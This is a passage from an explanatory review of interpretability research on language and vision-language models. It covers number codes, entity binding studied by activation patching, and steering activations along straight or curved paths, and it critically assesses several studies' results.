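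Many analyses remove asymmetry before it can be measured. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the similarity ratings for each pair of items over both orders, and representational similarity analysis uses distances that are symmetric by definition. When Caglar and colleagues made their confusion tables symmetric, the estimated trade-off between information and error changed shape, most of all for ResNet-152, the system whose errors were most concentrated.

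### Code, computation or readout

A model can give a wrong answer because its input codes are poor, because a later computation goes wrong, or because it fails to turn a correct result into the right output. These faults can produce similar errors, so researchers usually can't identify the cause from the errors alone and need to look at the activations as well.

When models wrongly compare numbers written in different notations, the error probably comes from how they produce answers rather than how they encode the numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, but a linear probe identified the larger number from their activations 93% to 99% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B almost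 always named the second number, so their errors mainly reflect an extreme response bias rather than the lack of a usable code for size.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the models' prompts included a worked example and the probes' prompts didn't. Unlike the models, the probes had also been trained on the task. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so they could learn to give the right answer, although it may have changed the codes too.

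*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap when a model has to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When the model chose wrongly, a linear probe trained on its last layer still identified the right value 74% of the time.

In other cases the model seems to recall the numbers it needs but never compute the result. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 when they had to recall two numbers and add them. The two numbers were easier to read from the activations when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The share recovered was 55% for wrong answers and 34% for right ones in DeepSeek V3, and 82% and 72% in Kimi K2. The sum was nearly absent when the answer was wrong, and appeared among the two most prominent numbers 10 to 16 times more often when the answer was right.

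The input codes can also contribute to errors. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) checked whether wrong answers in addition and subtraction involved numbers that a probe misread from their embeddings, and concluded that the quality of these codes is one factor in arithmetic ability. It also reports that adjusting the embeddings to fit the pattern its probe had found can reduce the errors. This intervention is stronger evidence than the link alone, because a number that is rare in the training text might both have a poor code and appear in few examples of arithmetic.

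## Patching: how models keep track of who goes with what

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model can usually answer the question "Who loves pie?" The pairing is new, so the model can't have memorised it in training, and something in its activations must link "Ann" to "pie". Psychologists call the problem of forming such links the binding problem. Most of the evidence about these links comes from activation patching, because a table of distances between the codes for the names and foods might suggest where the link is but couldn't show that the model relies on it.

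### One patch, step by step

Patching takes three runs. In the original run, the model gets "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and answers "Ann". In the counterfactual run, it gets a different text, such as "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?", and the researchers save the model's activation at the last token in one layer. In the third run, they give the model the original text again but replace the activation at that token and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

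The answer in the third run depends on what the saved activation contained. If it encoded "look in the first pair", the patched model should answer "Pete", the name in the first pair of the original text. If it encoded "find whoever goes with pie", the answer should still be "Ann".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer. A positional mechanism uses the pair's place in the list, a lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself. For the original text about Pete and Ann, one can choose three counterfactual texts so that each mechanism changes the answer to "Pete" in only one case:

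| Counterfactual text | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie? | Pete | Ann | Ann |
| Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam. Who loves jam? | Ann | Pete | Ann |
| Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie. Who loves pie? | Ann | Ann | Pete |

The patch is useful only in certain layers, which in Gemma 2 2B are layers 16 to 18. In an early layer, the last token doesn't yet contain the link, so the patch has no effect. In a late layer, it already contains the answer, so the patched model gives the answer from the counterfactual run.

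### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the first detailed account of these links in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They patched activations at the names and attributes in the text instead of at the last token. For example, they gave their main model, LLaMA 30B, a text in which Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked it for each person's city. When they replaced the activation for "France" with one for another country, taken from the first sentence of a different text, the model gave that country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob.

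The new country's activation must therefore have included something that linked it to the first person, whoever that was. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activation for attribute $a$ in pair $k$ is a sum,

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is a binding vector that marks the pair. Names get binding vectors too, and the model answers by finding the country whose mark matches the name's.

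To test this, they averaged the difference between the activations for second and first countries over 500 samples. The countries themselves average out, which leaves the difference between the two binding vectors. Adding it to the first country and subtracting it from the second should make the model swap the pairs. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

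| Change | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries by random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

A model that had lost track of the pairs would score about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the tested model consistently swapped them. Swapping both sets of vectors restored the right answers, as the theory predicts.

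They then used LLaMA 13B to test how far apart two binding vectors have to be. They removed the difference between the two pairs' vectors, which reduced accuracy to chance. Next they gave each pair a new vector from the plane through the model's own vectors for the first, second and third pairs, keeping one fixed and moving the other across a grid. Accuracy was near 50% when the two vectors were close together and consistently high when they were far apart, even at points between or beyond the vectors the model produces.

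Random directions don't work as binding vectors. In a test with three pairs, random vectors gave 31% accuracy, about the same as guessing (33%), while the model's own vectors gave 88%. Vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, so binding vectors are at least partly independent of the subject matter.

The grid experiment is unusually direct evidence that nearby codes get confused. Feng and Steinhardt set the distances between codes and counted the resulting mistakes, whereas Shepard had to infer distances from people's mistakes. The experiment also relied on the model's own later layers to interpret the codes, rather than on an added classifier.

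Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended the idea to stories in which each person has several attributes, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the codes for the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction for the order in which the people appeared and another for the order of the relations. When the researchers moved the code for "Berlin" across this grid, the model's score for the answer "Berlin" fell smoothly with distance from the centre of its cell, and the highest-scoring answer changed at the borders between cells. A mechanism that picks the nearest code would produce much the same pattern. Shifting the codes in random directions had little effect on accuracy.

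The grid reflects meaning as well as order. Attributes had similar codes when they were attached to relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one. A model that relies on this grid should therefore confuse such attributes more often than others.

### Finding an answer in a longer list

Tests with only two or three pairs are easy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups and tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks.

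With longer lists, one pair of texts can also separate all three mechanisms. A short version of their design has four groups. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the model is asked what Ann loves. After the patch, the positional mechanism gives "jam", from the second group of the original. The lexical mechanism gives "ale", which goes with Ann in the original. The reflexive mechanism gives "pie", the answer in the counterfactual run. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

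With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. Lexical and reflexive answers were more common there. In groups of three items, the model used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, both mechanisms when it came second, and mainly the lexical one when it came last.

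This is because attention lets each token take in information only from earlier tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the activation for "pie" can include a mark for "Ann", but the activation for "Ann" can't include one for "pie". A question about Ann can therefore lead straight to "pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", the model first has to find "pie", then follow a pointer from there to "Ann".

The researchers tested whether the patched activation contained a pointer or the finished answer by using a counterfactual text in which Ann loves cod, a word absent from the original. If the patch carried the answer, the model should output "cod". It did so only when they patched the layer after the usual one. So the model could output an answer that wasn't in the original text, and the activation at the usual layer contained only a pointer, with nothing in the original for it to point to.

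Many answers in the middle of the list fitted none of the three mechanisms. They clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated and became rarer with distance from it. For example, a patch that points to the tenth group is more likely to produce the answer from the ninth or eleventh than from the fifteenth. Noisy codes arranged in a row would produce the same pattern. Items at the ends of a row are easier to identify because they have fewer neighbours, but this doesn't fully explain the results, because the errors also spread more widely when the signal pointed to the middle.

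### How the signals combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these findings in a formula that predicts the model's score for the answer in each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each contribute to the score of only one group. Their weights also depend on the place in the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

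A model can answer well with a vague positional signal when its lexical signal points to the same group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the positional signal points to group 10 of 20, with a peak score of 3 and a width of 2. On its own, it gives group 10 a probability of 25%, and groups 9 and 11 get 18% each. In an ordinary run, the lexical signal also points to group 10, and if it adds another 3 to that group's score, the probability rises to 87%. If a patch points the lexical signal to group 15 instead, the prediction splits, with 22% for group 15 and 20% for group 10.

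The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on one task, using 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They compared the predicted and actual probabilities on a scale where 1 means that they are identical and 0 means that they don't overlap:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
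| Positional signal as a spike instead of a curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only a positional spike | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which the paper reports as 95% agreement. Each comparison used probabilities averaged over 150 patches, which removes much of the variation between prompts, so this score doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The differences between rows are more informative. Exact position alone, which researchers had previously used to explain retrieval, does slightly worse than giving every group the same probability, and replacing the curve with a spike makes the full formula clearly worse.

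The formula also leaves out interactions between the signals, because it only adds them together. When the lexical signal pointed close to the positional one, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When the lexical signal pointed close to the reflexive one, the lexical effect shrank.

The mixture changes in long texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern held at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The lexical signal also weakened. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

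### Different mechanisms, different mistakes

These models all use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which gives every attention layer the distance between two tokens. Many newer models do not treat all layers the same way. For example, some layers use RoPE but can attend only to a short stretch of recent text, while others can attend to the whole text but have no position encoding.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that use RoPE throughout, and in none of the nine hybrid models. It accounted for 65% of the answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms in Qwen2.5 72B, the highest share, and 22% in a small Gemma 4 model, the lowest.

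These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. Limiting some layers to a short window did not reduce the use of position. Removing the position encoding from the remaining layers as well cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. A probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while its accuracy at reading the item's partner stayed at 99%.

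If the new hybrid design relies less on position and more on the words themselves, it should have more trouble with similar words. Enouen and Galhotra hid four values in a long text, each with a four-word label, and asked for one of them. When the labels had no words in common, the RoPE model was right 97% of the time and the hybrid 88%. When the labels shared two words, accuracy fell to 85% and 57%. With three shared words, the gap narrowed because both models did badly. The hybrid did much better than the RoPE model on tasks that asked for several values at once and didn't require rejecting similar labels, scoring 81% against 35% in one case.

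This fits the idea that the format of a code determines which items a model confuses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the hybrid already did worse when the labels were completely different, and the controlled comparison covers only models with 665 million parameters.

### The same information in two places

Patching can also show that a model uses one copy of some information but not another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of a series of characters. A probe could read a character's main trait from the tokens describing that character and from those describing the next one. The two copies lay in largely separate directions.

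In shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they patched each copy of the information about Alice in turn. When the model had to name the tall character, changing the activations for Alice's sentence changed the answer, but changing the copy in Bob's sentence had no effect. When the question was who came after Alice, changing the activations for Bob's sentence changed the answer. The patches showed that the model used the copy in Bob's sentence for questions about order but not for questions about who has which trait. A probe or a table of similarities would have shown only that information about Alice was present in both places.

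The results of patching studies on open models may not apply to the strongest models, which may bind items differently. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that force a model to attach two facts to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Most of the models they tested, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, often got questions about these sentences wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently successful.

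### Mixing up objects in pictures

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, have the same problem when they must distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines misbinding as a wrong answer that is true of another object of the same class, such as the colour of a neighbouring person's shirt. This definition excludes errors in which the model reports something that isn't in the picture.

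In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a caption that describes all but one of the coloured shapes in a picture. They used RSA, which compares tables of distances, and found that the activations at the last token reflected the missing object's position most strongly in layer 19, and its colour and shape in later layers. This suggests that the model first works out where the object is and then looks up its features, but the order of the layers alone doesn't prove it.

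They tested the second step by editing keys. An attention layer computes a key for each small patch of the picture. The key is a list of numbers that the layer compares with the current token's query, another list of numbers. For pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid, they calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position codes of two objects. The model then reported the other object's colour. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in layers 21 to 28 and much less effective in earlier layers. The model therefore uses position to find an object's features.

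To study mistakes, they compared pictures in which objects shared few or no colours and shapes with pictures in which they shared many. In a three-by-three grid, for instance, either every object had its own colour and shape, or the nine objects covered every combination of three colours and three shapes. The position codes were weaker when objects shared more features. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the last token's activation in layer 18 with an average from the pictures with little or no sharing, using only cases in which the missing object was in the same position:

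| Grid | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The patch recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that poor position codes cause some of the errors. But because the patch also supplied the correct position, it would fix either a blurred code for the right place or a clear code for the wrong one, so the result doesn't show which the model originally had. The researchers also don't know why sharing features weakens the position codes.

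*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that overlapping codes could explain the errors. If the code for a red square is the sum of a code for red and a code for square, it overlaps with the code for a red circle, much as "dog" overlaps with "cat" in a tree-shaped code. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with this pattern and at 0.63 with one in which every combination has its own separate code. When the model searched for a particular object, its attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with that object. A model that finds positions by matching features could therefore pick up a blend of several positions. This fits the weaker codes that Assouel and colleagues measured, but showing that overlap causes the errors would require changing the overlap.

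In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this use of position in five models from three families. They traced most of the position signal to the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture before the language model receives it. Strengthening this signal across the whole picture corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about natural photographs.

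### Blurred positions or interference

When a model wrongly answers with an item from a neighbouring position, its position codes might be blurred, or it might find the right item but have information about nearby items interfere with its decision. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested these explanations on 15 models with a task from psychology. The model reads a series of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter $N$ places earlier. When $N$ was 2, the models typically reported a match for 79% of "lures", letters that matched a letter one place away from the correct position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

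Some of the evidence favours interference. When the models missed a real match, the attention heads most important for the task usually gave the correct position at least as much attention as its neighbours. When $N$ was 2, they failed to do so in only 16% of misses. Making attention more selective raised $d'$, a measure of how well a model separates matches from non-matches, by only 0.05. Removing half the information about which letter stood in each of the other positions raised it by 0.60.

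That last comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the intervention spared only the correct position and so indirectly marked the target for the model. The intervention would also have helped if attention had been reading a neighbouring letter by mistake. When models wrongly accepted a lure, their attention was on a neighbouring position more than 90% of the time, as the theory of blurred positions predicts. Gong replies that these heads search for the letter itself, so they should find it wherever it is. A probe supports this reply. When $N$ was 2, it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted, so the information about position was available but had little effect on the models' decisions.

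Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patches can't show which explanation applies to their lists. The researchers replaced the signal at the last token before the model retrieved the answer, so the errors could have come from a vague signal, similar marks on neighbouring groups, or interference during retrieval. It is also unclear whether a patched activation resembles anything the model would produce on its own.

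## Steering along straight lines and along curves

Steering moves an activation step by step along a path, rather than replacing it all at once as patching does. This lets researchers watch how the output changes. If the shape of the codes governs what a model does, a path that follows the shape should have different effects from one that cuts across it.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question. The model had to name the day a few days after a given day, the month a few months after a given month, the letter one or two places after a given letter, or the age of someone a few years older than Alice.

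### One curve for activations, another for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28, near the end of the model, and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer. For example, the average for Wednesday included "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". They kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and drew a smooth curve exactly through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for days and months and an open line for letters and ages. They specified the order of the letters and ages themselves, but inferred the order of the days and months from the angles of their averages around a circle.

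They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer, with one extra entry for all other words. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, by the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}.$$

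The Hellinger distance between two outputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the model gives Tuesday 80% and Wednesday 20% on one question, and the reverse on another, the distance is 0.45. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because when the model puts most of its probability on one day, the rest goes mainly to the days on either side.

Distances along the two curves matched closely. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve:

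| | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are less impressive than they look. Distances along any two curves that pass through 91 ages in the same order will rise together. Even if the steps on each curve varied independently, with a standard deviation of half the average step, the correlation would be about 0.99. The comparison is also unfair to straight lines, because it compares the straight-line distance between activations with the distance along a curve of outputs. Direct Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so by that measure the outputs for ages 20 and 40 may be about as far apart as those for 20 and 90. A fairer test would compare direct distances between activations with direct distances between outputs.

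### From Tuesday to Friday

Correlations can't show that the model uses the curve, so Wurgaft and colleagues steered along it. They replaced the activation at the last token with each of 50 points on a path, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. The straight path between the averages $h_0$ and $h_1$ is

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The curved path is

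$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two averages along the curve, and $s$ maps a position to an activation. Suppose Tuesday is at position 1 and Friday is at position 4. A third of the way from Tuesday to Friday is position 2, which is Wednesday, and two thirds of the way is position 3, which is Thursday.

Along the curve, the output probability moved from each day to the next, but along the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words got more probability than any single day.

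A flat circle explains only part of this. If the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from both Wednesday and Thursday, and 0.97 from both Tuesday and Friday. A readout that picks the nearest day would therefore still pass through Wednesday and Thursday, but it would pick them on only 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the arc.

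A straight path from Tuesday to Friday skips Wednesday and Thursday altogether only if the days' codes also differ outside the plane of the circle. If each day's code has an extra part in a direction of its own, a mixture of Tuesday and Friday contains none of Wednesday's or Thursday's extra part. When these parts are longer than 0.55 of the circle's radius, the nearest day on the straight path is always Tuesday or Friday. Such parts are likely in a late layer, where the model is about to give each day its own score.

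To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues took the output at each point on a path and found the closest point $q$ on the output curve. They scored the gap as $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero when the two match, and added up the gaps along the path. A lower total means more natural outputs:

| | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
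| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path did about 2.8 times better on average. Some of this advantage comes from how the curve was constructed. It passes exactly through the average activations for the days in between, and those activations should produce the matching answers. A stricter comparison would use a chain of straight segments from each day to the next. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, this chain is never more than a tenth of the radius from the arc, so it might do nearly as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a path should visit the intermediate days, but weak evidence that the positions between days mean anything. It is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that the weekday codes are seven separate states.

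### Working backwards from the outputs

The reverse test began with the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, such as Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began with a straight line and adjusted ten points on it, without using the activation curve. They then scored how closely the result followed that curve, with 1 for a perfect match:

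| | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the forward test, because nothing in the search pulled the path towards the average activations. The setup still favoured a match somewhat, because the search could change the activations only along the 32 directions in which they varied most for these questions, and the score ignored departures from the curve in directions along which the curve hardly extends. The match for ages is also rather loose.

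### How much of the activation changes

The forward test has a more serious problem. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest from the original question. On the straight path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers with a blend of two averages. This also erased any other information the activation held about that question, which could make the outputs less natural regardless of the path's shape.

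Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared the two paths within the same 64 directions and found almost no difference in naturalness. They also tried a third path, along a surface that a small network had learned. The table gives the naturalness score, where lower is better, followed by the probability of the target answer at the end of the path:

| | Straight | Curve through averages | Learned surface |
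|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101; 5% | 0.101; 5% | 0.009; 20% |
| Months | 0.112; 13% | 0.115; 13% | 0.046; 47% |
| Letters | 0.026; 6% | 0.023; 6% | 0.035; 7% |
| Ages | 0.188; 14% | 0.208; 14% | 0.531; 79% |

The shape may still matter, because neither of the first two paths had much effect on the model's answer, and paths with little effect will naturally score alike. On the weekday questions, the most likely next word was a weekday at only 4% to 5% of the points along these two paths.

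We also don't know why the curve failed here when it had worked for Wurgaft and colleagues in the same number of directions. Oozeer and colleagues report using a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and they reworded each question many times, which may explain the difference. We can't tell how much of the 2.8-fold advantage comes from the curve until someone tests both paths in the same directions, in a setting where both change the answer.

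### A surface learned without labels

The learned surface is an attempt to do without the correct answers and their order, which one needs to draw the curve. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network, the encoder, to turn each activation into a short list of numbers. The training made the distance between two lists match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the same two questions. They then searched for the path with the smallest length as the encoder measures it:

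$$L = \sum_k \sqrt{\|J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\|^2 + \varepsilon\,\|\Delta_k\|^2}.$$

$\Delta_k$ is the step from point $\pi_k$ to the next one, and $J(\pi_k)\Delta_k$ is how far that step moves the encoder's list. Steps are penalized more when they change the output more, and the small number $\varepsilon$ ensures that every movement has some penalty. The method still requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven days.

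For weekdays, they also computed the model's true sensitivity to each step and used it to find the shortest path. This path differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, so the encoder is a good substitute in this case.

The learned path raised the probability of the target in all four tasks, but its outputs were more natural only for days and months. On the age task, it passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the curve through the averages.

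The gains may come from replacing the whole activation rather than from following the surface. On the learned path, Oozeer and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, and every version of their encoder that they confined to the 64 directions failed to steer the model. Their results can't separate the two explanations without a test of a straight path through the full space, which they list as future work.

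### The mean and spread of a sequence

The model states the days and ages outright in its answers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a model's less direct estimate of the distribution behind a list of numbers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread.

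The activations for means from 300 to 700, with the spread fixed at 100, formed a curve. The activations for spreads from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, formed a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations in the last layer from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500 but the spread grew well beyond 100, whereas steering along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread much closer to its original value.

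This side effect isn't an inevitable result of moving in a straight line. The model turns its last activation into scores for each number, and those scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant. If this step were exactly linear, the point halfway along the line would average the two sets of scores. For two perfect bell curves with the same spread, the average depends on

$$\tfrac12\left[(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2\right] = (x-500)^2 + 200^2.$$

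The constant $200^2$ drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, so the result is a bell curve centred on 500 with the original spread. The wider predictions must come from ways Llama departs from this ideal. For example, it rescales the activation before computing the scores, and its scores may be inaccurate for numbers far from the mean. The experiment therefore shows how one model encodes a mean, but it doesn't show that a mean needs a curved code.

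Without steering, the model doesn't always follow a path with constant spread either. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean soon followed, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A wide prediction is reasonable just after such a switch. Whether steering should avoid this widening depends on what one wants to keep fixed.

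### When a straight direction is good enough

Steering in a straight line often works, even for concepts with curved codes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a condition for following a concept's codes with one fixed direction $v$. If $\varphi(u)$ is the code for value $u$, then

$$\varphi(u+\delta) - \varphi(u) \approx v\,\delta$$

must hold over the whole range of interest. Its example of a failure is the helix $\varphi(t) = (t, \cos t, \sin t)$. A probe can read $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but adding $\pi$ to that coordinate leaves the other two unchanged, so the result is a distance of 2 from the correct code.

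If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the straight push still works perfectly. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) describes a similar division in a tiny attention model that reads a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and reports the largest so far. The model's number codes formed a curve, but one straight direction carried most of the information about size, and the remaining directions identified the number.

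They patched the two parts separately. Suppose the sequence is 300, 500, 600. Replacing the size part of the code for 500 with that of 800 should make the model keep answering 500 even after it reads 600. Replacing the identity part instead should make the model answer 800 in place of 500, then switch to 600 as usual. The size patch had the intended effect on order at 40% of the relevant positions and changed the number's identity at under 1%. The identity patch changed identity at 92% and order at under 3%.

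The patched codes combined parts of two numbers, so they lay off the curve, but they still had selective effects. This is good evidence that steering doesn't always have to preserve the curve's whole shape. However, the model had only one attention layer and one task, and the size patch often failed when the numbers were close together.

A straight path is also adequate over short distances. On the weekday circle, the arc between neighbouring days is only 3% longer than the straight line, but between days three apart it is 38% longer. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) use this ratio in *PersonaManifold* to judge when the curve matters for the personas that a model can adopt. They collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models and linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. Where the route along these links is about as long as the straight line, their curved steering is equivalent to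 straight steering. They report that most of the advantage of curved steering comes where the two lengths differ most.

They also tested whether distance along the links predicts behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly predicted 68% of the time which of two personas behaved more like a third, compared with 62% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. Part of this modest gain comes from giving more weight to directions in which personas rarely differ, which alone raised the score to 64%.

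### How far the result reaches

The main experiments use concepts with a well-known order and questions whose answer is the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, flattery and persuasion may be harder to steer, because nobody knows the right coordinates for them and they show up over many words instead of in the next one.

Averaging also hides some of the structure. When the larger Llama 3.1 70B answered weekday questions with additions of up to 20 days, the averages for different ranges of additions formed separate circles stacked into a curved cylinder. A single average per weekday would merge these circles, even though the model was less certain on the ones for larger additions.

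"Natural" also has a narrow meaning here because the output curve comes from questions with one correct answer. An even split between Tuesday and Friday therefore counts as unnatural, though in ordinary text the context may leave both days plausible. When Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that mixed two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, the region that a straight path crosses.

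Wurgaft and colleagues also tested steering in a setup from Park and colleagues, in which a model learns from the prompt that unrelated words lie on a grid. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position on that axis and had little effect on the position on the other, so this method of steering isn't limited to single curves or to familiar concepts. However, the researchers supplied the grid's coordinates.

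In the other experiment, they trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. When they steered the activations along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight line, the car blurred, then jumped to its destination. The pictures are useful evidence, but the correlation of 0.99 between the activation and output curves is not, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations.

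Many of the researchers behind this work are at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks and hopes to use its findings to control them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents the geometry of activations as a crucial frontier for that purpose. The company therefore has an interest in curved steering working well. That is a reason to look closely at the choice of tasks and the straight path used for comparison, but it isn't evidence that the measurements are wrong. The code is public, and Wurgaft and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

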